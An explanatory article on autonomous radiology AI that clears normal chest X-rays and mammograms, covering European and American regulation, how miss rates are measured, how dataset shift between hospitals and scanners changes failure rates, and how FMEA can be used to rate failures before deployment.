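# How autonomous radiology AI fails, and why its failure rates differ between hospitals, scanners and patients

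## What autonomous radiology AI decides and what counts as a failure

Autonomous radiology AI is software that analyses a medical scan and issues the final result without a radiologist, the physician who specialises in interpreting scans. Radiologists have worked with software since the early 2000s, but nearly all of it marks or sorts images that a physician then reads. The two best-documented products that replace this reading hold European certificates for one task, clearing examinations that look normal. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, does this for chest X-rays. Software from the Berlin company Vara does it for mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer.

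Vara says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, and Oxipit says up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care may show no abnormality. Each scan still needs a report, and radiologists are in short supply, so letting software clear the normal ones is attractive. But if it clears a sick patient's scan, that patient goes home with a normal report and nobody has a reason to look again. How often this happens depends on the hospital, the scanner and the patients as well as on the software.

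### From scanner to report

Suppose a family doctor sends a man with a lingering cough for a chest X-ray. The detector records how much radiation passed through his chest, and the machine's processing turns that signal into a greyscale picture, adjusting its contrast and sharpness. The picture goes into the hospital's image archive (the PACS), which forwards a copy to the AI software. A neural network, a program trained on a very large number of earlier X-rays, then converts the picture into a score, say from 0 to 1, that is higher for more suspicious pictures.

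The software then compares the score with a fixed threshold, the *operating point*. If the man's X-ray scores above it, the X-ray joins the radiologist's list. If not, the software files a normal report in the archive, and the family doctor receives that report as the final one. This is *autonomous reporting*. ChestLink's official statement of intended use, which Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* quotes, allows exactly these two outcomes. (Hardian Health is a digital-health consultancy, and it wrote the commentary in 2022.)

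Commercial systems can use more than one score and one threshold. The South Korean company Lunit (2025) publishes a diagram of its product INSIGHT CXR4 in which two networks examine each chest X-ray. One searches for a list of target findings, and the other produces a "normal flagging" score that is compared with a threshold. An X-ray that passes both checks gets a pre-filled normal report. Lunit sells CXR4 to assist radiologists, so this report is a draft and not an autonomous result, but autonomous systems get from X-ray to report in much the same way.

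Raising the threshold clears more examinations and saves more of the radiologists' time, but it also misses more abnormal examinations. *Sensitivity* is the share of abnormal examinations that the software flags, *specificity* is the share of normal examinations that it clears, and the *clearance rate* is the share of all examinations that it reports as normal without a human reader. Engineers usually choose the threshold by *calibration*, which means picking the one that gives the rates they want on a sample of examinations.

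However, the sample comes from particular machines and patients, and other hospitals have different ones. A hospital's scanners, image processing, patients, referral pattern, computer systems and working practice together make up the *deployment environment*. Any difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use is *dataset shift*. This is called *acquisition shift* when the scanner, its settings or its processing cause the difference, and *prevalence shift* when a different share of the patients have the disease. In both cases the threshold stays the same while the scores or the mix of patients changes.

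Oxipit gives two reasons for limiting ChestLink to X-rays that any radiologist would call normal. Radiologists often disagree about subtle findings on a flat greyscale image, and they know the patient's history, whereas the software receives only the picture. This limit makes the report simple to write. It does less to simplify detection, since software can only recognise an X-ray as plainly normal by ruling out everything that might be wrong with it.

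### Autonomous, triage and assistive products

Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, concedes that the field uses "autonomous" loosely. In his account of the certificate, Vara distinguishes autonomous systems from two older kinds of tool. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks a region for the radiologist to inspect. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) also rates how suspicious the region is. Both are *assistive*, meaning that a radiologist reads every image with the software's output alongside. An autonomous system reports the case in the radiologist's place. Muff names IDx-DR, which checks images of the eye for damage from diabetes, as the first such system in diagnostic imaging, though it is used in ophthalmology rather than radiology.

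*Triage* software changes which scan a radiologist reads first. The American regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, covers devices that notify clinicians of urgent images. Such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and ordinary care stays the default for every patient. Lunit's American triage product, a typical example, flags chest X-rays with signs of fluid around the lung or a collapsed lung and leaves every X-ray in the queue, according to the summary that Innolitics hosts.

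Vara calls its autonomous product "autonomous triage", but it is not triage in the American sense, because the mammograms it clears leave the queue.

Some assistive products closely resemble autonomous ones. Vara's *Challenging the status quo* describes an older mode in which the software sorts mammograms into "normal", "no classification" and highly suspicious, and pre-fills the report for the normal group while keeping the radiologist involved. An independent second reader falls between assistive and autonomous software, and Vara (2026) reports European approval for one. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software supplies one of the two readings, so a person still sees every examination.

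Most of what researchers know about failures comes from assistive and triage products, not autonomous ones. A network that misses a small tumour in an assistive product could presumably miss it in an autonomous one too, but what happens to the patient afterwards is different.

### What Europe has certified

In March 2022, Oxipit announced that ChestLink had received a CE mark, which attests that a product complies with EU law. According to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, the mark opened 32 European countries to the software. ChestLink is in Class IIb under the EU Medical Device Regulation. Rule 11 of that regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in Class IIa by default, in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.

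Hardian Health guesses, without having seen the technical file, that Oxipit argued for class IIb because a missed abnormality could seriously harm a patient but not kill one. The consultancy found this reasonable for outpatients whose X-rays wait months in a backlog. It also complained that Oxipit had not said publicly whether ChestLink was for outpatients or emergency departments. That complaint is fair, because the two groups differ in how ill they are. You can't tell from the class alone whether a product is autonomous. *Annalise Enterprise CXR granted CE Mark under MDR class IIb* announces the same class for a product that only supports a radiologist's decision.

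A CE mark also doesn't determine whether a hospital may lawfully use the product autonomously. Hardian Health pointed out in 2022 that European and British radiation-protection law requires a trained human to evaluate X-rays, and that data-protection law restricts automated decisions about patients. National rules may have changed since then.

Oxipit proposes introducing ChestLink in three stages. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays to estimate how many it could clear. The software then drafts reports on live examinations, and hospital staff and Oxipit's own doctors check them. It reports alone only in the third stage. The second stage resembles a *silent trial*, in which a system runs on live examinations but its results do not affect care, though it is not quite one if staff use the drafts. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a listing on the Swedish imaging company's marketplace, describes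 the current workflow for adult patients, in which ChestLink signs off the normal X-rays and radiologists receive the rest in order of priority, with marks for up to 75 kinds of finding.

Vara announced its certificate, also in Class IIb, at the start of September 2026. The software may report examinations on its own if it classes them as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reports that the certificate covers only organised screening, so it excludes women who come with a lump or another symptom. Constantin also notes that PRAIM, the study Vara presents as its main evidence, tested a different mode of use. PRAIM followed 461,818 women, but its size cannot make up for that difference. Vara credits the certificate largely to a monitoring system that can return a site to full radiologist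 reading. The company does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately.

### The position in the United States

No radiology product appears to hold comparable permission in the United States, judging by public announcements up to early December 2026. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software, and its revised guidance of January 2026 leaves developers few ways to avoid that regulation. The American College of Radiology (ACR) interprets the guidance to mean that any function that analyses medical images to produce diagnostic recommendations remains under FDA oversight.

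The FDA's 2026 clearances went to tools that assist a human reader. In September, the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product that locates suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) announces clearances for two chest CT products, one that helps physicians assess lung nodules and one that measures calcium in the heart's arteries.

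Software that drafts a whole report comes nearer to autonomy. In 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to two such products for chest X-rays, one from the start-up Cognita in March and Aidoc's First Read in June. The designation brings closer contact with the agency and a prioritised review, but it does not permit sale. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, noted that the FDA had authorised none of these drafting tools, although radiologists were already using some in research studies. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* still described Cognita's models as investigational in November, and Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) described Aidoc's the same way in December.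 With both products, a radiologist reviews the draft and makes the final decision.

In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, expressly including software that identifies normal examinations (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They objected that nobody had research-based criteria for showing that such software would work across clinical sites. The vendor Sectra (2026) has since advertised demonstrations of autonomous chest X-ray reporting for a Chicago trade meeting in November, with FDA clearance "being planned for selected applications".

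### Why the missing reader changes the analysis

The man with the cough might have a small tumour that the software scores as unsuspicious. With an assistive product, a radiologist also looks at the X-ray and may see the tumour, but may miss it if they trust the software too much. With American-style triage software, the X-ray keeps its ordinary place in the queue until a radiologist reads it. With autonomous reporting, the software's mistaken result becomes the final report, and the error comes to light only if the man gets worse, has another scan or happens to be included in an audit.

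The opposite error, scoring a healthy patient's X-ray too high, is less serious because a radiologist then reads the scan as usual, and the error only takes up reading time. Screening is more complicated, because Vara's certificate specifies "at least one" radiologist for flagged mammograms, while many programmes now use two. Because missing disease is worse than flagging a healthy scan, developers set the operating point for high sensitivity and accept that most of the scans they send to the radiologist will be normal, as Oxipit acknowledges about ChestLink.

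Clearing scans autonomously also removes a source of warning, because no radiologist looks at those scans and could notice a problem. In April 2026, the FDA refused a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology software from premarket review. The petition concerned software that radiologists use while looking at the images, and it argued that they readily notice changes in a device that affect safety. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency rejected this argument partly because a patient's true condition may not be known before the software's output leads to a misdiagnosis.

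An average error rate, such as missing 1% of abnormal scans, is therefore a poor guide to what will go wrong. Analysts also want to know the *failure modes*, the distinct ways the AI can fail, each described by its cause, its trigger and its effect on the patient. One failure mode, which a hospital could test for, would be that the AI scores tumours behind the heart too low when the image processing darkens that region, so that cancer goes untreated for months.

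### One thousand scans, three error rates

The same misses can look rare or common depending on how a published rate is calculated. If a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 abnormal and 900 normal, and the software clears 500, including 5 abnormal ones, those 5 misses are 1% of the cleared X-rays but 5% of the abnormal ones. The clearance rate is 50%, and the specificity is 55% because the software cleared 495 of the 900 normal X-rays.

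| The 5 misses divided by | Error rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 scans | 0.5% | how often the service as a whole produces a miss |
| the 500 cleared scans | 1% | the risk that an automatic normal report is wrong |
| the 100 abnormal scans | 5% | the risk that the software clears a patient with an abnormal scan |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these three figures. The second is often subtracted from 100% and reported as the *negative predictive value*, the share of cleared scans that really are normal, here 99%. Subtracting the third from 100% gives the sensitivity, here 95%.

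Negative predictive value can make software look better than it is where disease is rare. Lunit (2025) reports 99.5% for the normal flagging in its assistive product CXR4. That may reflect excellent performance, but in a population where one scan in 200 is abnormal, a program that cleared every scan without analysing it would reach the same figure. Sensitivity can be misleading when software clears very few scans. If the imaginary hospital lowered its threshold until the software cleared only 100 scans, one of them abnormal, sensitivity would rise to 99%, but the risk of error in each automatic report would still be 1%. Software that cleared nothing would have 100% sensitivity. A sensitivity figure for an autonomous product is therefore of little use without the clearance rate.

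Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the software catches, but experienced readers confuse it with the share of "normal" results that are correct. Oxipit claimed 99% sensitivity for ChestLink in 2022, and Hardian Health took this to mean that about 99 in 100 of its "normal" results were correct. In a hospital where 500 of 1,000 patients have abnormal scans, software with 99% sensitivity misses 5 of them. If it clears 100 scans in all, including those 5, one in 20 of its automatic reports is wrong.

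### Who decides that a scan was abnormal

All these calculations depend on knowing which scans were abnormal. The method for deciding this is called the *reference standard*, and it can be expert review, biopsy or years of follow-up. According to AuntMinnie, in a Danish study of ChestLink with 1,529 patients, two chest radiologists judged the X-rays without seeing the software's output, and a third settled their disagreements.

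One patient from that study shows how the choice of reference standard can change the number of failures recorded. A 44-year-old man came to hospital with chest pain and breathlessness. ChestLink classed his X-ray as normal, and so did the radiologist who wrote the original report. Five hours after the X-ray, a CT scan, which shows the chest in cross-section, revealed disease in his lungs. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) presents the case as the software's only miss of a "critical" finding. If the investigators had used the original hospital reports as their reference standard, the software would have agreed with the report, and the study would have recorded no critical misses.

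Suppose that the imaginary hospital's routine reports had also overlooked 2 of the 5 abnormal scans that the software cleared. An evaluation against those reports would find 3 misses among 98 abnormal scans, or about 3%, although the true figure is 5%. The measured miss rate is too low whenever the radiologists who grade the software overlook the same abnormalities it does.

The number of failures also depends on which findings count. An old healed rib fracture is an abnormality, but missing it harms nobody. The Danish radiologists had a category for X-rays that were abnormal yet unremarkable, and ChestLink classified nine of these as normal. Those nine are errors only if the definition of failure includes missing unremarkable abnormalities. RSNA explains "unremarkable" in a later Danish study as having no clinically significant findings, so a scan can qualify without being strictly normal.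 The most important figure for patients is the number of *clinically significant misses*, meaning examinations cleared as normal although they show a finding that should have changed the patient's care. Deciding which findings should have changed care takes judgment, and radiologists will differ on that as well.

At launch, Oxipit reported 99% sensitivity, along with "zero clinically relevant errors" in pilots that had processed more than 500,000 X-rays. Both can be true if the AI cleared some abnormal X-rays and the reviewers thought none of the abnormalities important. But the reviewers were Oxipit's medical staff and the hospitals' own radiologists, and Oxipit did not explain in the announcement how they established that a cleared X-ray was normal. Hardian Health asked for that information and suggested that several radiologists working blind should have to agree that an X-ray was normal,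 perhaps with follow-up CT.

Mammography is harder still, since imaging alone often cannot confirm or exclude cancer. A biopsy can, but doctors do not biopsy women whose mammograms look normal. The evidence on a cleared mammogram therefore comes later, from whether the woman is found to have cancer before or at her next screening, and whether a radiologist who goes back to the old images can see it there.

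## Why the same system fails at different rates in different places

When two hospitals run the same network with the same threshold but miss disease at different rates, the difference must come from the scans, the patients, or how people decide which scans were abnormal. Probability theory helps separate these causes, which need different remedies.

### Two ways to split one distribution

Let x stand for an image and y for the patient's true state, 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy. The *joint distribution* p(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of image and disease at one hospital. It splits into two factors in two ways:

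p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The vertical bar means "given". In the first version, p(y) is the share of patients with the disease, and p(x | y) describes what scans look like in patients with and without it. In the second, p(x) describes the hospital's scans as a whole, and p(y | x) is the probability that a patient with a particular scan has the disease. The network's score estimates p(y | x), or at least should rise with it.

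Both versions are always true, so algebra alone can't determine which one to use. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) choose between them by asking whether editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label. Erasing a tumour from a mammogram would not change a biopsy result, because the tumour would still be in the breast. The disease causes the appearance of the image, so the first version fits. If the label is a radiologist's verdict on the image, editing the image could well change it. The image then causes the label, and the second version fits.

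The choice matters because a cause can change while the mechanism that links it to its effect stays the same. A winter epidemic raises p(y) for pneumonia without altering what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. Only p(y) changes in the first version, but both terms change in the second.

Labels that developers extract from routine radiology reports are often hard to classify, because the radiologist may have known the patient's blood test results as well as seeing the scan. *Causality matters in medical imaging* also discusses whether a very experienced reader's labels could substitute for biopsy results, and says there may be no single correct answer.

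They add one more quantity, z, the patient's actual anatomy, of which the image is an imperfect measurement. If disease affects the image only through the anatomy, the appearance term splits again:

p(x | y) = the sum over all z of p(x | z) p(z | y)

Castro and colleagues distinguish the effects of disease on the body from the effects of the scanner on the image, and identify five types of dataset shift.

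| Type of shift | Term that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | p(y) | An emergency department has more pneumonia than a family practice |
| Manifestation | p(z given y) | Tumours are smaller at one site than at another |
| Acquisition | p(x given z) | A hospital buys a new detector or updates its image processing |
| Population | p(z), and through it p(x) | One site's patients are older |
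| Labelling (Castro's "annotation") | p(y given x) | One hospital counts healed fractures as abnormal |

Other researchers use different names. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call a change in p(y) "label shift", a change in p(x) alone "covariate shift" and a change in p(y | x) "concept shift". Definitions also differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, define prevalence shift as a change in p(y) that leaves p(y | x) unchanged, whereas Castro and Guan hold p(x | y) fixed. Holding p(x | y) fixed suits disease better, since the same faint shadow is more likely to be pneumonia during an epidemic.

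### The same sensitivity with more disease

Suppose an autonomous system has 97% sensitivity and 35% specificity at two hospitals that each take 1,000 scans. At one hospital, 500 of the scans are abnormal, and at the other, 100 are.

| | 500 abnormal scans | 100 abnormal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans that the software clears | 15 | 3 |
| Normal scans that the software clears | 175 | 315 |
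| All cleared scans | 190 | 318 |
| Misses as a share of cleared scans | 7.9% | 0.9% |

The software misses 3% of abnormal scans in both hospitals, but about one automatic report in 13 is wrong at the hospital where disease is common, compared with one in 106 where it is rare. The software also clears a smaller share of scans at the high-prevalence hospital, 19% compared with 32%.

In general, if π is the prevalence, the share of automatic normal reports that are wrong is

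π (1 − sensitivity) / [π (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) specificity]

To get down to 0.9% with the same specificity, the high-prevalence hospital would need software with a sensitivity of about 99.7%. A negative predictive value measured in a screening programme therefore can't be applied to an emergency department. For much the same reason, *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, an analysis of tuberculosis tests, recommends that testing policies address the disease and population of each setting.

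Prevalence also changes the best threshold, even though it doesn't change any scan's score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a scan is abnormal are the overall odds in the hospital multiplied by a factor that depends only on the image, p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0). The overall odds are 1 to 9 in the low-prevalence hospital and 1 to 1 in the other, so the same image has nine times the odds of disease in the second hospital. A scan with a 1% risk in the first hospital has a risk of about 8% in the second. If both hospitals think one miss is as bad as 99 unnecessary readings, both should clear only scans with a risk below 1%, which requires a lower score threshold where disease is more common.

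In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of changing prevalence on 30 public classification tasks, including some with X-rays, MRI scans and endoscopy images. They trained a research network for each task and tuned its threshold on data with equal numbers in each class. Then they drew new test sets in which the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. The tuned thresholds no longer worked well on these sets. Because the researchers changed prevalence by resampling, the experiment isolates its effect but leaves out other differences between real hospitals.

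Their remedy has five steps:

1. Estimate the prevalence at the new site, for example from medical records.
2. Refit the conversion from raw scores to probabilities, giving each class in the development data a weight equal to its new prevalence divided by its old one.
3. Measure performance by expected cost, which multiplies each error rate by the local prevalence and by the harm of that error.
4. Choose the decision rule that makes this cost smallest.
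5. Check the result on real data from the site.

The first four steps need no labelled scans from the new site. The correction reduced expected cost by an average of 25% compared with leaving the networks unchanged, but Godau and colleagues treated both kinds of error as equally bad, which would not suit autonomous reporting. The method also assumes that disease causes the image and that p(x | y) is the same at both sites. Few developers seem to make such corrections. Of 53 publications that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

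### A scanner that lowers every score

Suppose the scores of abnormal scans follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the software clears every scan that scores below 0.5. That threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the software misses 6.7% of abnormal scans. The hospital then buys a scanner whose images lower every score by 0.5. The mean for abnormal scans falls to 1.5, only one standard deviation above the threshold, and the software now misses 15.9% of them.

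If healthy scans' scores had mean 0 and the same spread on the old scanner, the software cleared 69% of them there and clears 84% on the new one. With one scan in ten abnormal, the overall clearance rate rises from 63% to 77%. A manager who watched only the overall rate would think the software had improved.

A common measure of accuracy, the area under the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, or AUC, wouldn't reveal the problem either. The curve plots the share of abnormal scans that the software flags against the share of healthy scans that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every score doesn't change the order of the scans, so in this example the AUC is 0.92 on both scanners.

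In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) built a research model for finding cancer on mammograms. On unfamiliar scanners, its AUC held up but its sensitivity and specificity changed. The team included staff of Kheiron Medical Technologies, but the model was not an autonomous product. Guan and colleagues describe a similar pattern outside imaging, in models for predicting kidney injury. Over nine years, the models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the true rates.

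Some scanner changes do more damage than this. If new image processing hides faint shadows but leaves large ones visible, the scores of subtle cases fall further than the rest. This changes how the scans rank by score and lowers the AUC.

### Subtler disease

The prevalence example assumed that sensitivity was the same in both hospitals. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but concedes that features of the population can make them vary with prevalence. This variation matters for autonomous reporting because abnormal scans include both large tumours that any reader would see and faint nodules that half of readers would miss, and hospitals receive these in different proportions. Sensitivity is an average over this mixture, so it changes when the mixture does. Epidemiologists call this a *spectrum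 effect*, and it falls under manifestation shift in the table above.

Suppose the software's scores average 3 for obvious disease and 1 for subtle disease, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. With the threshold at 0.5, the software misses 0.6% of the obvious cases and 31% of the subtle ones. At a hospital where 80% of the disease is obvious, it misses 6.7% of cases overall. At a clinic where half is obvious, it misses 15.7%. Both sites use the same software and scanner, and any given image would get the same score at either one.

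These figures almost match those of the scanner example, so a hospital that counted only its misses couldn't tell whether a new scanner or a new mix of patients was responsible. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about bias between groups of patients. Differences in prevalence, in how disease presents and in labelling can look alike in the data but need different remedies. In the imaginary clinic, the AUC provides some evidence of the cause. With healthy scores still centred on 0, it falls from 0.94 to 0.87 because subtle disease is harder to separate from health.

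Spectrum effects may also make the error rate at the low-prevalence site higher than prevalence alone suggests. A site with little disease may see it early, before it is obvious. If sensitivity there were 90% instead of 97%, the software would clear 10 abnormal scans along with the 315 normal ones, and 3.1% of its automatic reports would be wrong instead of 0.9%. Healthy patients also differ between sites. Those at a large hospital are more likely to have old scars or surgical wires on their X-rays, which may raise their scores and reduce specificity.

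Several of these shifts usually occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that every model tested did worse when moved between institutions, and considers Castro's five types of shift as possible reasons. The patients differed in age and race, and the malignant cases numbered 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. The iCAD dataset had only two benign cases, too few to measure specificity.

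### Unfamiliar patients and different labels

Population shift can be harmless. Castro and colleagues show that a well-fitted model remains valid when the mix of patients changes, provided that a given image implies the same probability of disease everywhere and the training data covered the full range of the new patients. This guarantee does not extend to anatomy that was absent from the training data, so a network trained on adults might or might not give sensible scores to children's X-rays.

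Developers can create these gaps when they choose their data. If they exclude blurred or badly exposed scans, as many do for good reasons, the software will first process such scans in a hospital. Requiring a biopsy result for every case causes a related problem. Doctors don't biopsy patients whose scans look normal, so the dataset will contain few of the scans that an autonomous system would clear.

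A network can also learn a false association when differences in patients and scanners occur together. In an example from the published version of Castro's paper, a research dataset contains mostly younger men scanned for prostate cancer on a powerful MRI machine, and clinics then use the model on older patients with weaker machines. A model trained on data where age and image quality vary together may treat image quality as a sign of cancer. Experiments can show whether a particular model relies on this shortcut.

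Labelling shift differs from the other kinds of shift because the failure rate can change while the software, the scans and the patients all stay the same, as with the nine unremarkable Danish X-rays. Labelling also affects training, because a network trained on radiologists' readings learns to imitate those radiologists, including what they habitually leave out of reports. Castro and colleagues see no clear general solution to labelling shift, and suggest that experts may have to relabel some or all of the scans.

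### Networks that differ only by chance

Besides differences between hospitals, the network itself can contribute to uneven failure rates, because the training data doesn't fully determine what it learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the development sites. Like two equations with three unknowns, the development data allows many solutions. It doesn't determine how the network should treat images unlike any it contains, so the network's behavior on those images depends on arbitrary factors.

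D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs of the retina, which are not radiology but pose a similar problem. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. The networks' AUCs were close together on the standard test set of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from training, the AUCs were more spread out, by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared how predicted risks related to true rates in two of the networks. The two networks were nearly the same in this respect on all four familiar camera types, but clearly different on the new one.

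The effect was easier to see with everyday photographs. Fifty retrainings of one standard network averaged 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average dropped to 20% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. In a similar test on skin photographs, accuracy varied more between models for some skin types, but sampling noise could account for this in most of those types.

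These networks were trained in the same way but failed differently, so a mismatch between development and deployment data can't be the whole explanation. The retinal result comes from 287 images and one camera, so it's weak evidence about how large the differences are in practice, and it can't be used to estimate a figure for radiology. But it does undermine the assumption that a retrained network will perform as before at every hospital if it matches the old version on the vendor's own test set. A hospital whose scanner was not in that test set can't conclude that its miss rate is unchanged, and would have to test the new version to find out.

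### What a new threshold can and cannot repair

The scanner that lowered every score by 0.5 is the easiest to correct. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0 restores both the 6.7% miss rate and the 69% specificity exactly. If the hospital also keeps its old scanner, it needs two thresholds, because any single threshold would be wrong for at least one scanner.

Choosing the new threshold normally requires scans with known diagnoses, and in breast screening those diagnoses can take years to arrive. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues avoided this requirement for their mammography model by replacing each score from the new scanner with the score at the same percentile on the old one. This largely restored the intended balance of sensitivity and specificity, and 500 cases from the new scanner and 1,000 from the old were enough for stable results. The method keeps the scores in the same order, so it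 can't correct poor ranking on the new scanner or raise the AUC.

The method also assumes that prevalence is about the same on both scanners, and it could do serious harm if it isn't. In the imaginary scanner example, if the scanner stayed the same but the share of abnormal scans rose from 10% to 50%, scores would rise because more patients were ill. Matching the ranks would lower the scores until the software again cleared 63% of all scans, and it would then miss about 32% of the abnormal ones instead of 6.7%. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. Correcting for prevalence can also make matters worse when the real cause is a scanner. Monitoring software designed to distinguish the two causes is a recent development.

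A real change in prevalence requires the kind of adjustment that Godau and colleagues propose. That adjustment doesn't make the software better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, so the high-prevalence hospital can either accept more wrong reports or lower the threshold and clear fewer scans.

When disease is subtler, lowering the threshold catches more of it but clears fewer healthy scans. The imaginary clinic where half the disease is subtle could bring its miss rate back down from 15.7% to 6.7% by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about −0.1. The software would then clear 45% of healthy scans instead of 69%. At some point the clearance rate is too low to justify running the software.

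Changing the threshold can't restore a model's ability to rank abnormal scans above healthy ones. That ability suffers when a scanner obscures the signs of disease or the patients are unlike any in the training data. The remedy is to retrain the network on suitable data or stop using it for those scans. Adding a little information to the old model may not be enough. In *The silent trial*, a model for detecting obstructed kidneys did much worse on new patients than on its original data. The researchers suspected three causes: the children were younger (averaging 35 weeks old, compared with 61 in the original data), more of the obstructions were on the right side, and the images looked different even after being prepared the same way. When they gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, its AUC improved slightly and its other measures did not change.

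Retraining has its own risk, because underspecification means the new network may behave differently on scans that nobody tested. A certified product is also under strict legal change control, and Roschewitz and colleagues note that a manufacturer must agree any automatic adjustment with regulators in advance. If a hospital finds a shift it can't explain, its one quick and safe option is therefore to send the affected scans back to radiologists until someone finds the cause.

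## Listing failures before use: risk analysis and algorithmic audit

Hospital staff can try to list what might go wrong before they switch the software on. If they wait for missed findings to reveal a bad threshold, they may not learn of the problem until a patient's tumour has grown. The usual method for listing failures is *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), which hospitals adopted from the aerospace and car industries in the early 1990s.

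### Rating failures one by one

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes a version of FMEA in which a team from several professions draws a flowchart of a risky process. The team lists how each step could fail, why, and what would then happen to the patient. They rate each failure on three scales, multiply the ratings, and recommend changes to prevent the failures. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises first-time teams to plan 10 to 15 hours of meetings, even for a narrow topic.

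For an autonomous chest X-ray service, the flowchart would follow the man with the cough from the radiographer who positions him to the family doctor who acts on the report. It would include the software's check, before scoring, that it can handle that kind of image. Each step can fail in several ways.

The scales usually run from 1 to 10. *Severity* is how badly the failure could harm the patient, and *occurrence* is how often it is likely to happen. *Detectability* runs backwards, so a 10 means that nobody is likely to notice the failure before it does harm. The product is the *risk priority number* (RPN), which *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* defines as

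RPN = S × O × D

The ratings in the next table are invented, but their occurrence scale comes from two English hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied. On that scale, 5 means once every six months, 8 means at least once a month and 9 means every three or four days. "With a reader" means that a radiologist also looks at every X-ray, as with an assistive product.

| Failure | S | O | D with a reader | RPN with a reader | D without | RPN without |
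|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software clears an X-ray with a faint nodule | 9 | 5 | 5 | 225 | 9 | 405 |
| The software accepts an X-ray that cuts off the bottom of the lungs, and clears it | 7 | 7 | 2 | 98 | 8 | 392 |
| The software files a normal result under another patient's X-ray | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 | 9 | 162 |

When no radiologist checks the AI's output, severity and occurrence stay the same, but detectability gets worse, by an amount that depends on the failure. Radiologists overlook many faint nodules themselves, so the number in the first row less than doubles. Any radiologist would see that the lower lungs were missing, so that number rises fourfold. A radiologist would probably also notice a normal report on an obviously abnormal X-ray, so that number triples. A team that borrowed its ratings from an assistive product would therefore most underestimate the risk of failures that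 a radiologist would easily catch.

The table can also help decide where to direct effort. An automatic check that the patient and examination numbers on the report match those on the image might lower the detectability score in the third row to 2 and the RPN to 36. A radiographer or a second program could reject badly framed pictures. The faint nodule has no such simple safeguard. If a radiologist re-read a random 5% of the cleared X-rays, 19 out of 20 missed nodules would still go unseen.

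A radiologist's signature on the report doesn't necessarily make errors easier to detect either, because a radiologist who signs without opening the image can't notice a nodule. According to Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections*, written after a British imaging congress, Britain's radiation rules currently permit autonomous reporting only under certain conditions, and concerns seem to fade if a radiologist can sign off the automatic report and the hospital has robust quality checks. However, detectability is already poor for X-rays that no one reads. Oxipit cites a 2024 survey in which 33% of British radiology departments were either issuing automatic reports or leaving certain studies unreported for lack of staff.

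### The trouble with multiplying ratings

Critics object that the multiplication has no mathematical meaning. The ratings are *ordinal*, which means they rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are. On the English teams' scale, a 9 for occurrence means every three or four days and a 5 means every six months, so a rating 1.8 times as high stands for a failure about 50 times as frequent. Shebl and colleagues compare a failure rated 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detectability with one rated 8, 3 and 8. Both score 192, but one more point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216.

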